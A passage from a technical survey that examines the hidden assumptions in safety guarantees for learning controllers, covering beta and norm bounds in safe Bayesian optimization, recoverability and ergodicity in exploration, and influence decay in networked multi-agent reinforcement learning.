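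Wendl and colleagues proved that this keeps the expected cost within its limit in every learning episode with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof does not require knowing the true dynamics, but it assumes that they lie within a stated distance of the simulator and that the cautious policy is safe for all dynamics within that distance. It also assumes random disturbances with a bell-shaped distribution, known limits on how sharply the dynamics can change, and reliable estimates of the learned model's error. The theory obtains these estimates from a type of model related to Gaussian processes, whereas the experiments use neural networks.

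Tangri and Calliess's method tests each new policy on records from the current safe one, so it needs no limit on the simulator's error. A poor simulator only makes more candidates fail the test or need a lot of real data to pass. The researchers tried the method on three tasks, with deliberately optimistic simulators and 20 training runs per task, and the safety guarantee held on all three. Constrained policy optimization, which learned directly in the target environment, often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit. The target environments were themselves simulations, so the method has not yet been tested on a physical machine.

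Tangri and Calliess replace the accurate simulator with a safe starting policy and records that cover what the new policy would do. If the old policy always starts braking 20 metres from the wall, its records include no braking at 17 metres, and no amount of similar data can justify the change. The old policy has to vary its braking point, and each new policy can differ from it only moderately. The method also assumes independent trials and real dynamics that stay fixed, which Tangri and Calliess acknowledge is untrue of many systems in continuous operation. A cart's brakes wear, for example, so its operators would have to discard old records periodically and check again that the current policy is safe.

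## Checking the constants in guarantees for learned models

When engineers have no reliable model of a machine, they can learn one from measurements. A safety proof then needs a bound on the learned model's error at untested settings. The usual theorems give this bound as a formula whose constants the user must supply.

Controller tuning is the simplest case. Suppose an engineer tunes a few numbers in a drone's controller by flying with different values and scoring each flight. An unknown function f gives the score for each setting x, and a setting is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. Some settings would crash the drone, so the search has to avoid them from the first flight.

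### How SafeOpt chooses a setting

Sui and colleagues introduced SafeOpt for such problems in 2015. Like other safe Bayesian optimization methods, it uses past trials to choose the next one. SafeOpt models f with Gaussian process regression, which gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting. Both depend on a kernel, a formula for how strongly the scores of two settings are correlated. The kernel's length scale determines how quickly the correlation fades with distance. σ(x) is small near tested settings and grows with distance from them.

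The algorithm draws a band around the estimate, from μ − βσ to μ + βσ. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), used it to tune a drone's controller:

1. Start with a setting known to be safe, such as the existing controller.
2. Fit the model to all flights so far and compute the band.
3. Treat a setting as safe if the lower edge of its band is above the threshold.
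4. Among the safe settings, consider those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set, and fly the one with the most uncertain score.

If the true score f stays inside the band everywhere, every flight is safe. If β is too small, f can fall below the band, and the algorithm may approve a setting that crashes the drone.

### What goes into beta

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a proven value of β that software can compute directly:

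β = B + (R/√λ) · √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ))

- δ is the permitted chance that f leaves the band at any setting, at any time.
- R limits the measurement noise, whose extremes must be no more common than those of a bell curve with standard deviation R.
- λ is the noise variance that the regression assumes.
- K is the table of kernel correlations between the settings tried so far, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, grows with the number and variety of those settings.
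- B is an upper bound on the norm of f, a measure of its size and roughness.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 0.01, δ is 1% and the kernel gives each setting a correlation of 1 with itself. After one flight the second term, which is added to B, is about 4.3. After 20 flights it is 4.9 if all the flights used the same setting, and 13.9 if the settings were too far apart to be correlated.

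The norm depends on the kernel as well as on f. If a function equals +1 at one setting and −1 at another, its norm is at least 1.4 when the two settings are uncorrelated under the kernel, but at least 4.5 when their correlation is 0.9, because the function has to fall steeply between them. Measurements can therefore give a lower bound on the norm but not an upper bound, since f might have a narrow spike between the tested settings.

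Engineers also cannot work out the norm from a machine's design. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to turn realistic prior knowledge into a numerical upper bound, except in trivial cases. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat this conclusion for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*.

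The function f may be roughest in the region that the algorithm has to avoid. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that multiplies its distance from rest by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the distance shrinks towards zero, and with a = 1.0001 it grows without limit. A score based on that distance changes abruptly at the border between safe and unsafe settings, and B has to cover both sides.

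### Fixed values instead of the proven one

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proven β with a rule of thumb. Berkenkamp and colleagues used 2 for their quadrotor, and other teams used 3 or 4. The older formulas for β were hard to compute, or so conservative that they could prevent the algorithm from exploring at all. Most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026).

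In the example above, the noise term alone is more than twice as large as a β of 2. To see whether this matters in practice, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of exactly 10. They first fitted the model to 10,000 random data sets per function. With β = 2, the function left the band somewhere for 27% of the data sets on average. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with δ set to 1% wherever they used the formula.

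| Choice of β | Runs with an unsafe trial, worst function | Runs with an unsafe trial, average | Runs that never got started | Final performance, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 28.62% | 3.95% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula with B = 2.5, too low | 13.38% | 0.859% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula with B = 10, the true norm | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula with B = 20, too high | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

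On the worst function, a β of 2 led to safety violations in 2,862 of 10,000 runs, while the proven value with the true norm led to none. A norm bound of 2.5, a quarter of the true value, led to violations in 1,338 runs. Averaged across functions, the violation rate for that bound was 0.859%, below the permitted risk of 1%. But the theorem limits the risk for each function separately, and an engineer has only one machine, which may resemble the worst function.

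The formula is also more conservative than it needs to be. By the rule of three, 10,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate on a given function is below about 0.03%, far less than the permitted 1%. Because the formula is so conservative, nearly a third of the runs never got started even with the exact norm. Doubling B as a precaution raised that share to more than two thirds.

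A correct norm does not help if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues gave the model a length scale four times too long, violations returned. Engineers usually estimate the length scale from the data as they go, and the theorem does not cover this practice.

### The record on hardware

Fixed values of β have nonetheless worked on real machines. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge the reported successes on the quadrotor and other robots, and accept that a constant can be a useful heuristic. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* calls the resulting behaviour usefully "cautious".

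This evidence supports the method, but a few successful experiments cannot rule out the failure rates in the table. If 3.95% of runs contain a violation, ten runs have a 67% chance of containing none. Real controllers may also be easier cases than the artificial functions, so a β of 2 could be safer than the table's failure rates imply, but nobody can tell whether this holds for a new machine without knowing how rough its function is.

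Some of the successes may be due more to the engineers than to the algorithm. Fiedler and colleagues argue that choosing β by trial and error amounts to using a different method, because the trials can be unsafe. Trial and error is acceptable for a robot that survives its falls, and some optimization methods are designed to learn from crashes, but it is not acceptable where the first failure destroys the machine or injures a patient. Hardware runs with a fixed β and no violations therefore belong under "kept without the proof".

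### Replacing the norm with a slope

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy is an algorithm called LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. A Lipschitz constant L is a limit on how steeply a function can change. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to try next. To decide what is safe, it uses L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring a score y at one setting, it approves any other setting at distance D for which

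y − E − L·D ≥ h

Suppose a flight has a measured score of 0.8, the threshold is 0.5, the noise never exceeds 0.05 and the score changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The true score is at least 0.75, so it cannot fall below 0.5 within a distance of 0.125. This proof doesn't use β, a kernel or probability. In the same tests, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached 90.90% of the best possible performance.

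The comparison somewhat favors the method that uses L, because the researchers calculated L from the test functions themselves and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown machine. Tokmak and colleagues object that L and E are unknown in practice too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. Data can disprove a value of L, if two scores differ by more than the slope and noise allow, but cannot confirm one. The system that diverges when a is just above 1 is as much of a problem for a slope limit as for a norm bound.

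Even so, L is easier to justify because it has a physical meaning. It is the most that performance can change when someone turns a dial by one unit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. An engineer who uses a simulation must then check that it is accurate near the edge of the safe region.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak and colleagues still use the norm but estimate it during the search. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the measurements, computes their norms and sets B above at least 90% of them. A neural network can raise B further, but the proof does not rely on it. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, so sharp variation in the function elsewhere does not make the whole search more cautious.

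The proof assumes that the norm of the real function f is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. Tokmak and colleagues concede that no one has access to the distribution f comes from, and that the assumption amounts to a prior belief about f. The guarantee is also weaker than SafeOpt's. With the values in their experiments, it gives 99% confidence that a whole run is safe with probability at least 89%.

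In a test on 200 artificial functions, the estimate was too low for only two, well within the permitted 10%. But the researchers had built the test functions in much the same way as the random ones, so the key assumption was nearly true by design. They also tuned two parameters of a controller that balances a real Furuta pendulum (a pendulum on a rotating arm), and all 30 trials were safe. A method that is safe 89% of the time would be expected to produce a single clean run like this, but so would many less safe methods.

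Research on estimating the norm continues, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026). Among other recent extensions of SafeOpt, *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) still assumes a known norm, and *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) still requires the user to enter an upper bound. All these methods also need at least one safe setting to start from.

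### Accepting a fixed share of failures

A user who can tolerate some unsafe trials does not need to know anything about the shape of f. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) adjusts β according to results. Online conformal prediction corrects a model's uncertainty estimates by counting its past errors. The algorithm keeps a tally that rises after each unsafe trial and falls a little after each safe one, and a higher tally means a larger β. If the tally reaches a set level, β becomes infinite and only the original safe settings remain available until the tally falls.

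This mechanism keeps the share of unsafe trials within a chosen limit, whatever the function or kernel. With a limit of 10% and 20 trials, at most two can be unsafe. The limit cannot be zero, because the algorithm detects that its band is too narrow only when a trial is unsafe. If the safety readings are noisy, the user must also supply a bound on how often large errors occur, and the guarantee then holds with a chosen probability instead of always.

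Zhang and colleagues compared their conformal method with SafeOpt on an artificial function, giving both a kernel with the wrong length scale. SafeOpt is supposed to have no unsafe trials, but their running share exceeded 30% for a considerable part of the run. The conformal method stayed below its 30% limit throughout. One of their applications is film recommendation, where a choice is "unsafe" if the viewer rates it below four out of five. The guarantee, which allows some failures, suits that kind of harm better than it suits drone flights, where two permitted failures in 20 flights could wreck two drones.

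### A shield built on a learned model

The same constants appear when the unknown function is the dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield that learns how the system moves. Like one of the filters that Oh and colleagues tested on a simulated car, it lets the policy act only if a backup controller could then bring the system to safety. Here the prediction comes from the learned model, with a margin for uncertainty, and the predicted path must end in a region where the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely.

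The safety theorem assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated, meaning that its error never exceeds β times its predicted uncertainty. The paper's appendix justifies this assumption with a formula for β that again contains a norm bound. The program never computes that β and again uses a more convenient number in place of the proven one. It takes its margin from the normal distribution, which gives about 4.3 standard deviations for a permitted risk of one in 100,000 per step.

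The theorem also assumes that the predicted states follow a nearly normal distribution. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this assumption and consider it broadly confirmed, but in the obstacle-avoidance tasks the predictions failed a test for symmetry at every step from the 12th to the 20th. With 5,000 samples, the test detects even slight departures from symmetry. Such departures would hardly matter for a risk of 5%, but for a risk of one in 100,000 the result depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where a small departure can change the risk by a large factor.

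By the end of training, the shield was preventing all violations in ten simulated tasks, but some had occurred early on, before the model was well calibrated. The theorem applies only to a calibrated model, so these early violations do not contradict it, but they occurred when a learning system most needs protection.

The method also depends on the backup controller and its safe region, which someone has to provide in advance. In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot, the region was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The researchers derived that backup controller from the simulator's dynamics, which engineers would not have for an unknown machine.

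## Checking ergodicity and recovery from mistakes

Many proofs about learning machines assume ergodicity, which rules out permanent mistakes. The word also has a statistical meaning, and a system can be ergodic in one sense but not the other.

### Two meanings of one word

Work on exploration, including *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), usually calls an environment ergodic if any state can be reached from any other by following a suitable policy. A robot arm's environment is ergodic in this sense if the arm only opens and closes a door, because it can always undo its last move, but not if the arm can push a cup out of its own reach. Some papers use the word more strictly. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Auer, Jaksch and Ortner) reserves "ergodic" for environments in which every policy eventually reaches every state, and uses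 "communicating" for the weaker property, which can more plainly be called "reachability".

In the statistical sense, a reward process is ergodic if its average over one endless run equals its average over infinitely many parallel runs (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*). The expected value then also describes what a single machine will experience in the long run.

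Even when every state is reachable, one robot's long-run average reward can differ from the average across many robots. Suppose a robot could move freely between two rooms, but its policy keeps it in whichever room it starts in. A robot that starts in the better room will always earn more reward than the average robot. Baumann and colleagues prove that the two averages match in the long run if the system is finite, its dynamics stay fixed, and the policy leads to the same group of states from every start without locking into a cycle.

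Theorems about exploring an unknown environment usually need reachability. Theorems about expected cost, such as those for constrained Markov decision processes, can hold without matching averages, but the averages must match for an operator to use the expected cost to forecast one machine's lifetime cost. A run-time filter that keeps a system in a verified safe set needs neither property.

### Why exploration proofs need a way back

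The R-max algorithm (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) assumes that every unfamiliar action earns the highest possible reward. The learner therefore seeks out such actions, and either earns the reward it expected or gains information. An action stays unfamiliar until the learner has tried it a set number of times in the same state, so the learner has to return to that state repeatedly. A rover at the edge of a cliff could drive over it because that action is unfamiliar, and then be unable to return.

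Auer and colleagues put a price on mistakes. They define the diameter D of an environment as the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. Their algorithm's total loss of reward after T steps, compared with the best policy, is at most proportional to

D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The experience needed to bring the loss per step below a given level grows roughly with D². If the worst mistake takes 100 steps to undo instead of 10, the learner needs about 100 times as much experience. If it can never be undone, D is infinite and the bound is empty.

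Some proofs allow for traps by guaranteeing less. Kearns and Singh (2002) prove in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that, for discounted rewards, the learner soon has a nearly optimal policy from its current state. A rover at the bottom of a crater can satisfy this theorem, because no policy would do better from there. Brafman and Tennenholtz judge each policy by its worst starting state, which for this rover would be the crater floor. They consider their results interesting mainly where every state is reachable. An auditor should therefore check what a theorem compares the learner with.

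No algorithm can guarantee a good result when mistakes may be permanent and the learner has no further information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untested actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner cannot tell which is which before trying one. Useful theorems therefore have to assume that mistakes are recoverable, that the learner knows something in advance, or that it can get help.

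In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a harsher result for learners that eventually behave optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner must keep trying every action, including any that could destroy it, because one more try might bring maximal reward forever. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the learner, it is certain to be destroyed eventually unless it loses the ability to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever. The result is a strong argument against demanding optimality in every such environment, but few engineers need that. A delivery robot, for example, can do its job without learning the effects of driving into a river.

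Reachability can also fail harmlessly, when a model includes states the machine can never reach. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that earlier optimistic algorithms can then keep losing reward at a constant rate. Their algorithm avoids this without knowing in advance which states are unreachable.

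### Exploring only with a route home

Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most physical systems violate the reachability assumption, because they would break down before any reasonable exploration had taken place. A helicopter learning to fly, for example, cannot recover from a crash by itself. Moldovan and Abbeel instead propose exploring only with policies that keep the system recoverable. Whenever the operator recalls the system, a return policy must be able to bring it back with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level.

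The machine must be able to follow the return policy using only the information it has. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way home is to the left on one and straight ahead on the other. A route home exists on both maps, but a machine that cannot tell which map is correct has only an even chance of taking the right one.

Moldovan and Abbeel proved that even deciding whether any policy meets the safety level is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large case. Because finding the best such policy exactly is too hard, they calculate a lower bound on a policy's chance of getting home. The calculation uses the average of all the environments the machine considers possible and subtracts a penalty where those environments differ. Any policy whose lower bound meets the safety level is safe at that level, but some safe policies fail this test. In one small example, the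 method overestimated the risk by a factor of two.

They tested the method in a simulation of a Mars rover, using height data for a real area of two square kilometres. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only five, so it could easily get trapped in a crater. The table shows how much each version reduced the uncertainty of its map in 15,000 steps.

| Safety level | Reduction in map uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
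|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much. Safety and exploration did not conflict in this case. But a safety level of 100% was impossible, and a 2% chance of losing the only rover on a planet may be unacceptable. The probabilities also come from the rover's probabilistic model of the terrain, so they are only as accurate as that model.

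### Certifying the return before each step

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, offer a faster repair. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, extends SafeOpt from controller settings to places that a machine has to travel between. It starts with a small set of certified states and adds a new state only if it passes three tests:

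- The state is safe according to the measurements so far, allowing for their uncertainty.
- The machine can get there in one step from a certified state.
- A path through safe states leads from there back to the certified set.

For the last test, the algorithm builds a return set. It starts with the certified states, adds every safe state from which one action leads into the set, and repeats until nothing changes. A crater floor may be safe to stand on, but it is left out if every way out is too steep. Because each new state has a route back to the old ones, the machine can always return to where it started. The algorithm then sends the machine to measure the most uncertain certified state that might enlarge the certified set, and repeats the tests.

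The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the machine never visits an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. It replaces general reachability with other assumptions:

- The number of states is finite, and the machine knows exactly where each action leads.
- The unknown safety measure has a known bound on its norm and a known Lipschitz constant.
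- The measurement noise is bounded.
- The starting states are safe, and safe paths connect them all.

Knowing exactly where actions lead is a demanding assumption for a rover, because its wheels may slip. The return path must also stay open and be short enough for the battery, but the theorem doesn't limit the path's length. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version of their method that requires a return within a fixed number of steps.

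The bound on the norm leads to the same problem with β as before. In this theorem, β contains the term 300γ · log³(t/δ), where t is the number of measurements and γ measures how much information they can provide. With δ at 1% and γ at 1, the safety margin is more than 170 standard deviations at the first measurement. Turchetta and colleagues set β to 2 in their experiments, aiming for safety at each step instead of over the whole run.

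In a simulation of a rover on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars with a crater in one corner, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. A version without the return test quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. The comparison is good evidence for the value of return sets, but the run belongs under "kept without the proof" because it did not use the theorem's β.

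### When the average hides a single run

Small risks add up over a machine's life just as they do over repeated retraining. A machine can meet a guarantee of 99.9% safety per episode and still probably be destroyed within 1,000 episodes. If each episode has an independent 0.1% chance of destroying the machine, the chance that it is destroyed within 1,000 episodes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and within 5,000 episodes it exceeds 99%. To keep that chance below 5% over 1,000 episodes, the risk per episode would have to be less than about one in 19,500.

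A learner that scores each episode separately can miss this. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 90 points for a delivery by a direct route and 80 by a slower one. On each direct trip, the robot has a 1% chance of being destroyed by someone. The direct route is better per trip, averaging about 89 points. But a robot that always takes it completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, worth 8,910 points, and a robot on the slower route passes that total on its 112th trip. Matching averages would not show that the direct route is safe, because every robot on it eventually stops earning points, so in the long run the averages match at zero.

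Counting the expected reward over a whole lifetime corrects the delivery robot's choice, but it can lead to worse choices when gains and losses compound. Baumann and colleagues analyse a gamble in which a player stakes everything on a fair coin each round, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round.

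With a starting stake of 100, the average wealth after 100 rounds is about 13,150, but the typical player has about 0.52. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very lucky ones account for the high average. If players staked a quarter of their wealth each round, the typical player's wealth would grow by about 0.6% a round. An algorithm that maximises expected wealth would still stake everything.

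One remedy is to reward long-run growth directly. *Beyond expected value* (2025) adds an estimate of the growth rate along a single run to the usual objective. Baumann and colleagues report that existing remedies have so far worked only in fairly simple simulated tasks. The gamble is a poor model of ordinary collision costs, which add up instead of multiplying. It fits losses that reduce what is available for later rounds, such as money or working equipment.

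### Resets, spare hardware and human rescue

Engineers can reply that someone usually steps in after a real machine makes a mistake, to put the cup back on the table, repair the robot or send a replacement. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) models this help as a small probability ε of returning to a starting state at each step. Typical experiments reset the environment every 100 to 1,000 steps. If ε is above zero, every state the machine can reach from the start can also be reached from every other such state, so no state in the model is permanent. In a finite system with fixed dynamics, the long-run averages match too.

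Resets can be fairly rare, at least in simulation. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a second policy to undo what the first had done, and stopped the first when the second was unlikely to succeed. This led to fewer manual resets and fewer unsafe actions. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) trained learners to recognize when they were stuck and call for a person. On difficult object-handling tasks, this took only about 100 interventions in three million steps. But Sharma and colleagues found that both standard methods and those designed to work without resets struggled as interventions became rarer.

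A fleet operator also has some justification for using the average over parallel runs. An operator of 1,000 robots, each with a 0.1% risk of loss per episode, loses about one per round and can budget for it. Even a small operator benefits from spares. If one robot operates at a time, two spares reduce the chance of running out within 1,000 episodes from 63% to about 8%. This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they may not be if the robots share a policy and therefore its flaws.

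The reply fails when a reset cannot undo the damage. A new robot can replace one that hit a pedestrian, but the pedestrian is still injured. Rescue may also be impossible, as on Mars, or too slow, as in a cascading blackout. Xie and colleagues accept that their learner will inevitably enter some irreversible states while it learns to recognize them. That is reasonable if the robot might knock a cup onto the floor, but unacceptable if it might run someone over. Operators can therefore list the events that no reset would undo, guard against those with a filter or return set, and leave the rest to trial and error.

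A learner can also get help before it makes a mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. It proves that, in general, the learner must either ask constantly or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods. Plaut and colleagues later extended this exception to learners that must also earn reward, in environments with permanent mistakes and no resets. Such a learner's average reward approaches the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often.

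This theorem assumes that what the learner knows about one state carries over to similar ones. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the average loss per step after T steps shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving the bound takes about 16 times as many steps when n is 1, but about four million times as many when n is 10. The theorem measures the learner's performance against the mentor's, so a learner that matches a careless mentor satisfies the theorem and repeats the mentor's accidents.

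## Checking that influence decays with distance in a network

On a power grid or a road network, many controllers act at once, and each one's best action may depend on what all the others are doing. Theorems for such systems often assume that one controller's influence on another decays exponentially with the number of links between them. If that is true, each controller can learn from its neighbours alone.

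### Why each controller watches only its neighbours

Many learning algorithms estimate a Q-function, which gives the expected discounted reward after taking a certain action in a certain state. With many controllers, a full table of these values becomes too large to store. For 100 controllers in a line, each with two states and two actions, the table has 4¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If a controller's table covers only itself and its two direct neighbours, it has 4³, or 64, entries.

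Qu, Wierman and Li (2019) showed in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* when κ-hop truncation is accurate. With this shortcut, each controller keeps a Q-function that depends only on controllers within κ links. Under the decay property, changing the states and actions of all controllers further away changes the true Q-function by at most c · ρ^(κ+1), where c is a constant and ρ is less than 1. The truncated Q-function is then wrong by at most that amount.

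Their algorithm maximises reward and has no safety constraints. Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, gave each controller its own safety constraint, such as a limit on expected cost. The constraint applies to the controller's occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted. Each controller's policy may also use the states of other controllers up to κ links away.

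### The assumption in words and symbols

Ying and colleagues derive decay from a condition on the dynamics (their Assumption 3.2). They adapted it from *Dimension-Free Rates for Natural Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* by Alfano and Rebeschini (2021), who took it from statistical physics.

The condition uses a number M(i,j) for the influence of controller j on controller i. It is the largest change in the probabilities of i's next state that could result from changing only j's current state and action. To measure the change, one adds up the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. The result is 0 if j has no influence and 2 if the old and new outcomes do not overlap at all. For every controller i, the assumption requires

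Σⱼ e^(ω·d(i,j)) · M(i,j) ≤ χ, with ω > 0 and χ < 2/γ

where d(i,j) is the number of links between i and j, and γ is the discount factor. In words, the total influence on any controller must stay below 2/γ, even after distant influences receive extra weight that grows exponentially with distance. The total includes the controller's influence on itself, at distance zero.

When the condition holds, the error from ignoring everything beyond κ links shrinks in proportion to e^(−ωκ). But the constant multiplying this term grows without limit as χ approaches 2/γ. With γ = 0.99 and χ = 2.01, just below 2/γ, the bound on the Q-function's error starts at 394 times the largest reward per step, while the Q-function itself can never exceed 100 times that reward.

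### One neighbour is enough to break it

The assumption is easy to test on a deterministic system. If changing j's state changes i's next state at all, one outcome's probability falls from 1 to 0 and another's rises from 0 to 1. The absolute differences add up to 2, so every non-zero influence equals 2, whether the neighbour shifts a voltage by a thousandth of a volt or by a hundred volts.

A controller normally affects its own next state, which contributes 2 to the total. An influential neighbour one link away contributes 2e^ω, which is more than 2, so the total exceeds 4. The limit 2/γ is at most 4 when the discount factor γ is one half or more, so one such neighbour is enough to break the assumption. At the common value of 0.99, the limit is about 2.02, which leaves about 0.02 for the influence of all other controllers combined.

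This result depends on the controller's influence on itself. If its next state depended only on one neighbour, the total would be 2e^ω, and a small enough ω would satisfy the condition. But with γ = 0.99, ω would have to be below about 0.01, so the error would shrink by only about 1% per link.

Noise helps because it makes the possible outcomes overlap. Suppose the next state follows the deterministic rule with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise a random draw that ignores every state and action. Each influence then falls from 2 to 2(1 − ε). With γ = 0.99, ε has to be above about 0.49 with one neighbour and about 0.80 with four, as on a square grid. Few engineers would accept this much noise, since even the lower threshold means that the machine ignores its controls about half the time.

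Gaussian noise is more realistic, but the decay condition also allows neighbours little influence in this case. If a controller can move its own state by much more than the noise does, its influence on itself is still close to 2. The condition then allows a neighbour to shift the average next state by only about a fortieth of the noise's standard deviation.

The condition can also exclude the cases where control matters most. One of Qu, Wierman and Li's examples is an epidemic on a network, where each node is either healthy or infected. Suppose an infected node recovers with probability 0.3 per step and infects each of its four healthy neighbours with probability β. A node's influence on itself is then 1.4, and each neighbour's influence on it is 2β. With γ = 0.99, Assumption 3.2 holds only if β is below about 0.078. At that value, an infected node passes the disease on about once before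 it recovers, so the assumption fails for any outbreak that spreads much faster. It fails even if the policy includes good control measures, because M is defined by the worst case over all available actions, including doing nothing.

### Decay that comes from discounting

Assumption 3.2 is sufficient for decay but not necessary, so influence can still decay when the assumption fails. Qu, Wierman and Li proved that decay holds with ρ = γ whenever rewards are bounded, each controller's next state depends only on itself and its direct neighbours, and policies are equally local. Influence then crosses one link per step, so discounting has reduced the weight of a distant event by the time its effect arrives. Later methods, including those in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) and *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), use the same result.

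This removes the limit on the strength of the influences, but the decay can be very slow. At γ = 0.99, the error bound halves every 69 links, and κ must reach 458 for the bound to fall to 1% of its starting value. At γ = 0.5, κ = 6 is enough. Decay is faster if the effect of each controller's past states on its current state fades quickly. If the effect of the starting state is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, the bound at γ = 0.99 halves about every three links.

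Automatic decay also comes from discounting later effects, so the physical disturbance may not weaken at all. A blackout that travels 69 links at full strength counts for half as much only because it arrives 69 steps later. Discounting may be reasonable for lost revenue, but it is a poor reason to leave a hospital's power supply out of the calculation.

The result also does not carry over to the policies of Ying and colleagues. If a policy can respond to a state κ links away, a disturbance can cross κ links in a single step, so discounting gives no useful bound on the effect of controllers just beyond that range.

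Without discounting, influence may not decay with distance at all. In *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out that networks with an average-reward objective can encode hard problems such as graph colouring, so influence cannot decay in all of them. They prove that it does decay when interactions are weak enough, which on the scale used above means that the influences on each controller add up to less than 2. A controller that fully determines its own next state reaches that limit even without neighbours.

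In numerical tests, decay held with high probability on randomly generated networks. This is weak evidence about engineered systems, because random transition probabilities usually spread the next state over many possibilities, while engineers design most machines to respond predictably.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues still used the condition unchanged in November 2026, in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*. They also show that accurate local information may not lead to a good joint policy. In one example, two controllers each choose between actions *a* and *b*. They earn 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. If each starts out choosing *a* less than a third of the time, following the gradient leads both to *b*, and they stay there. Distance does not cause this failure, because both controllers can see everything. Zhang and colleagues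 restore convergence to the best policy by adding a strong bonus for random behaviour, but that policy is best only for the objective that includes the bonus.

### How much the error bound says

Decay enters the work of Ying and colleagues a second time, in a comparison between two kinds of policy. Their Proposition 3.4 starts with policies that can see the whole network and asks how much changes if each controller sees only κ links. It assumes that states further away change a policy's action probabilities by at most c · φ^κ, where φ is less than 1. The occupancy measure of each controller then changes by at most

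n · c · φ^κ / (1 − γ)²

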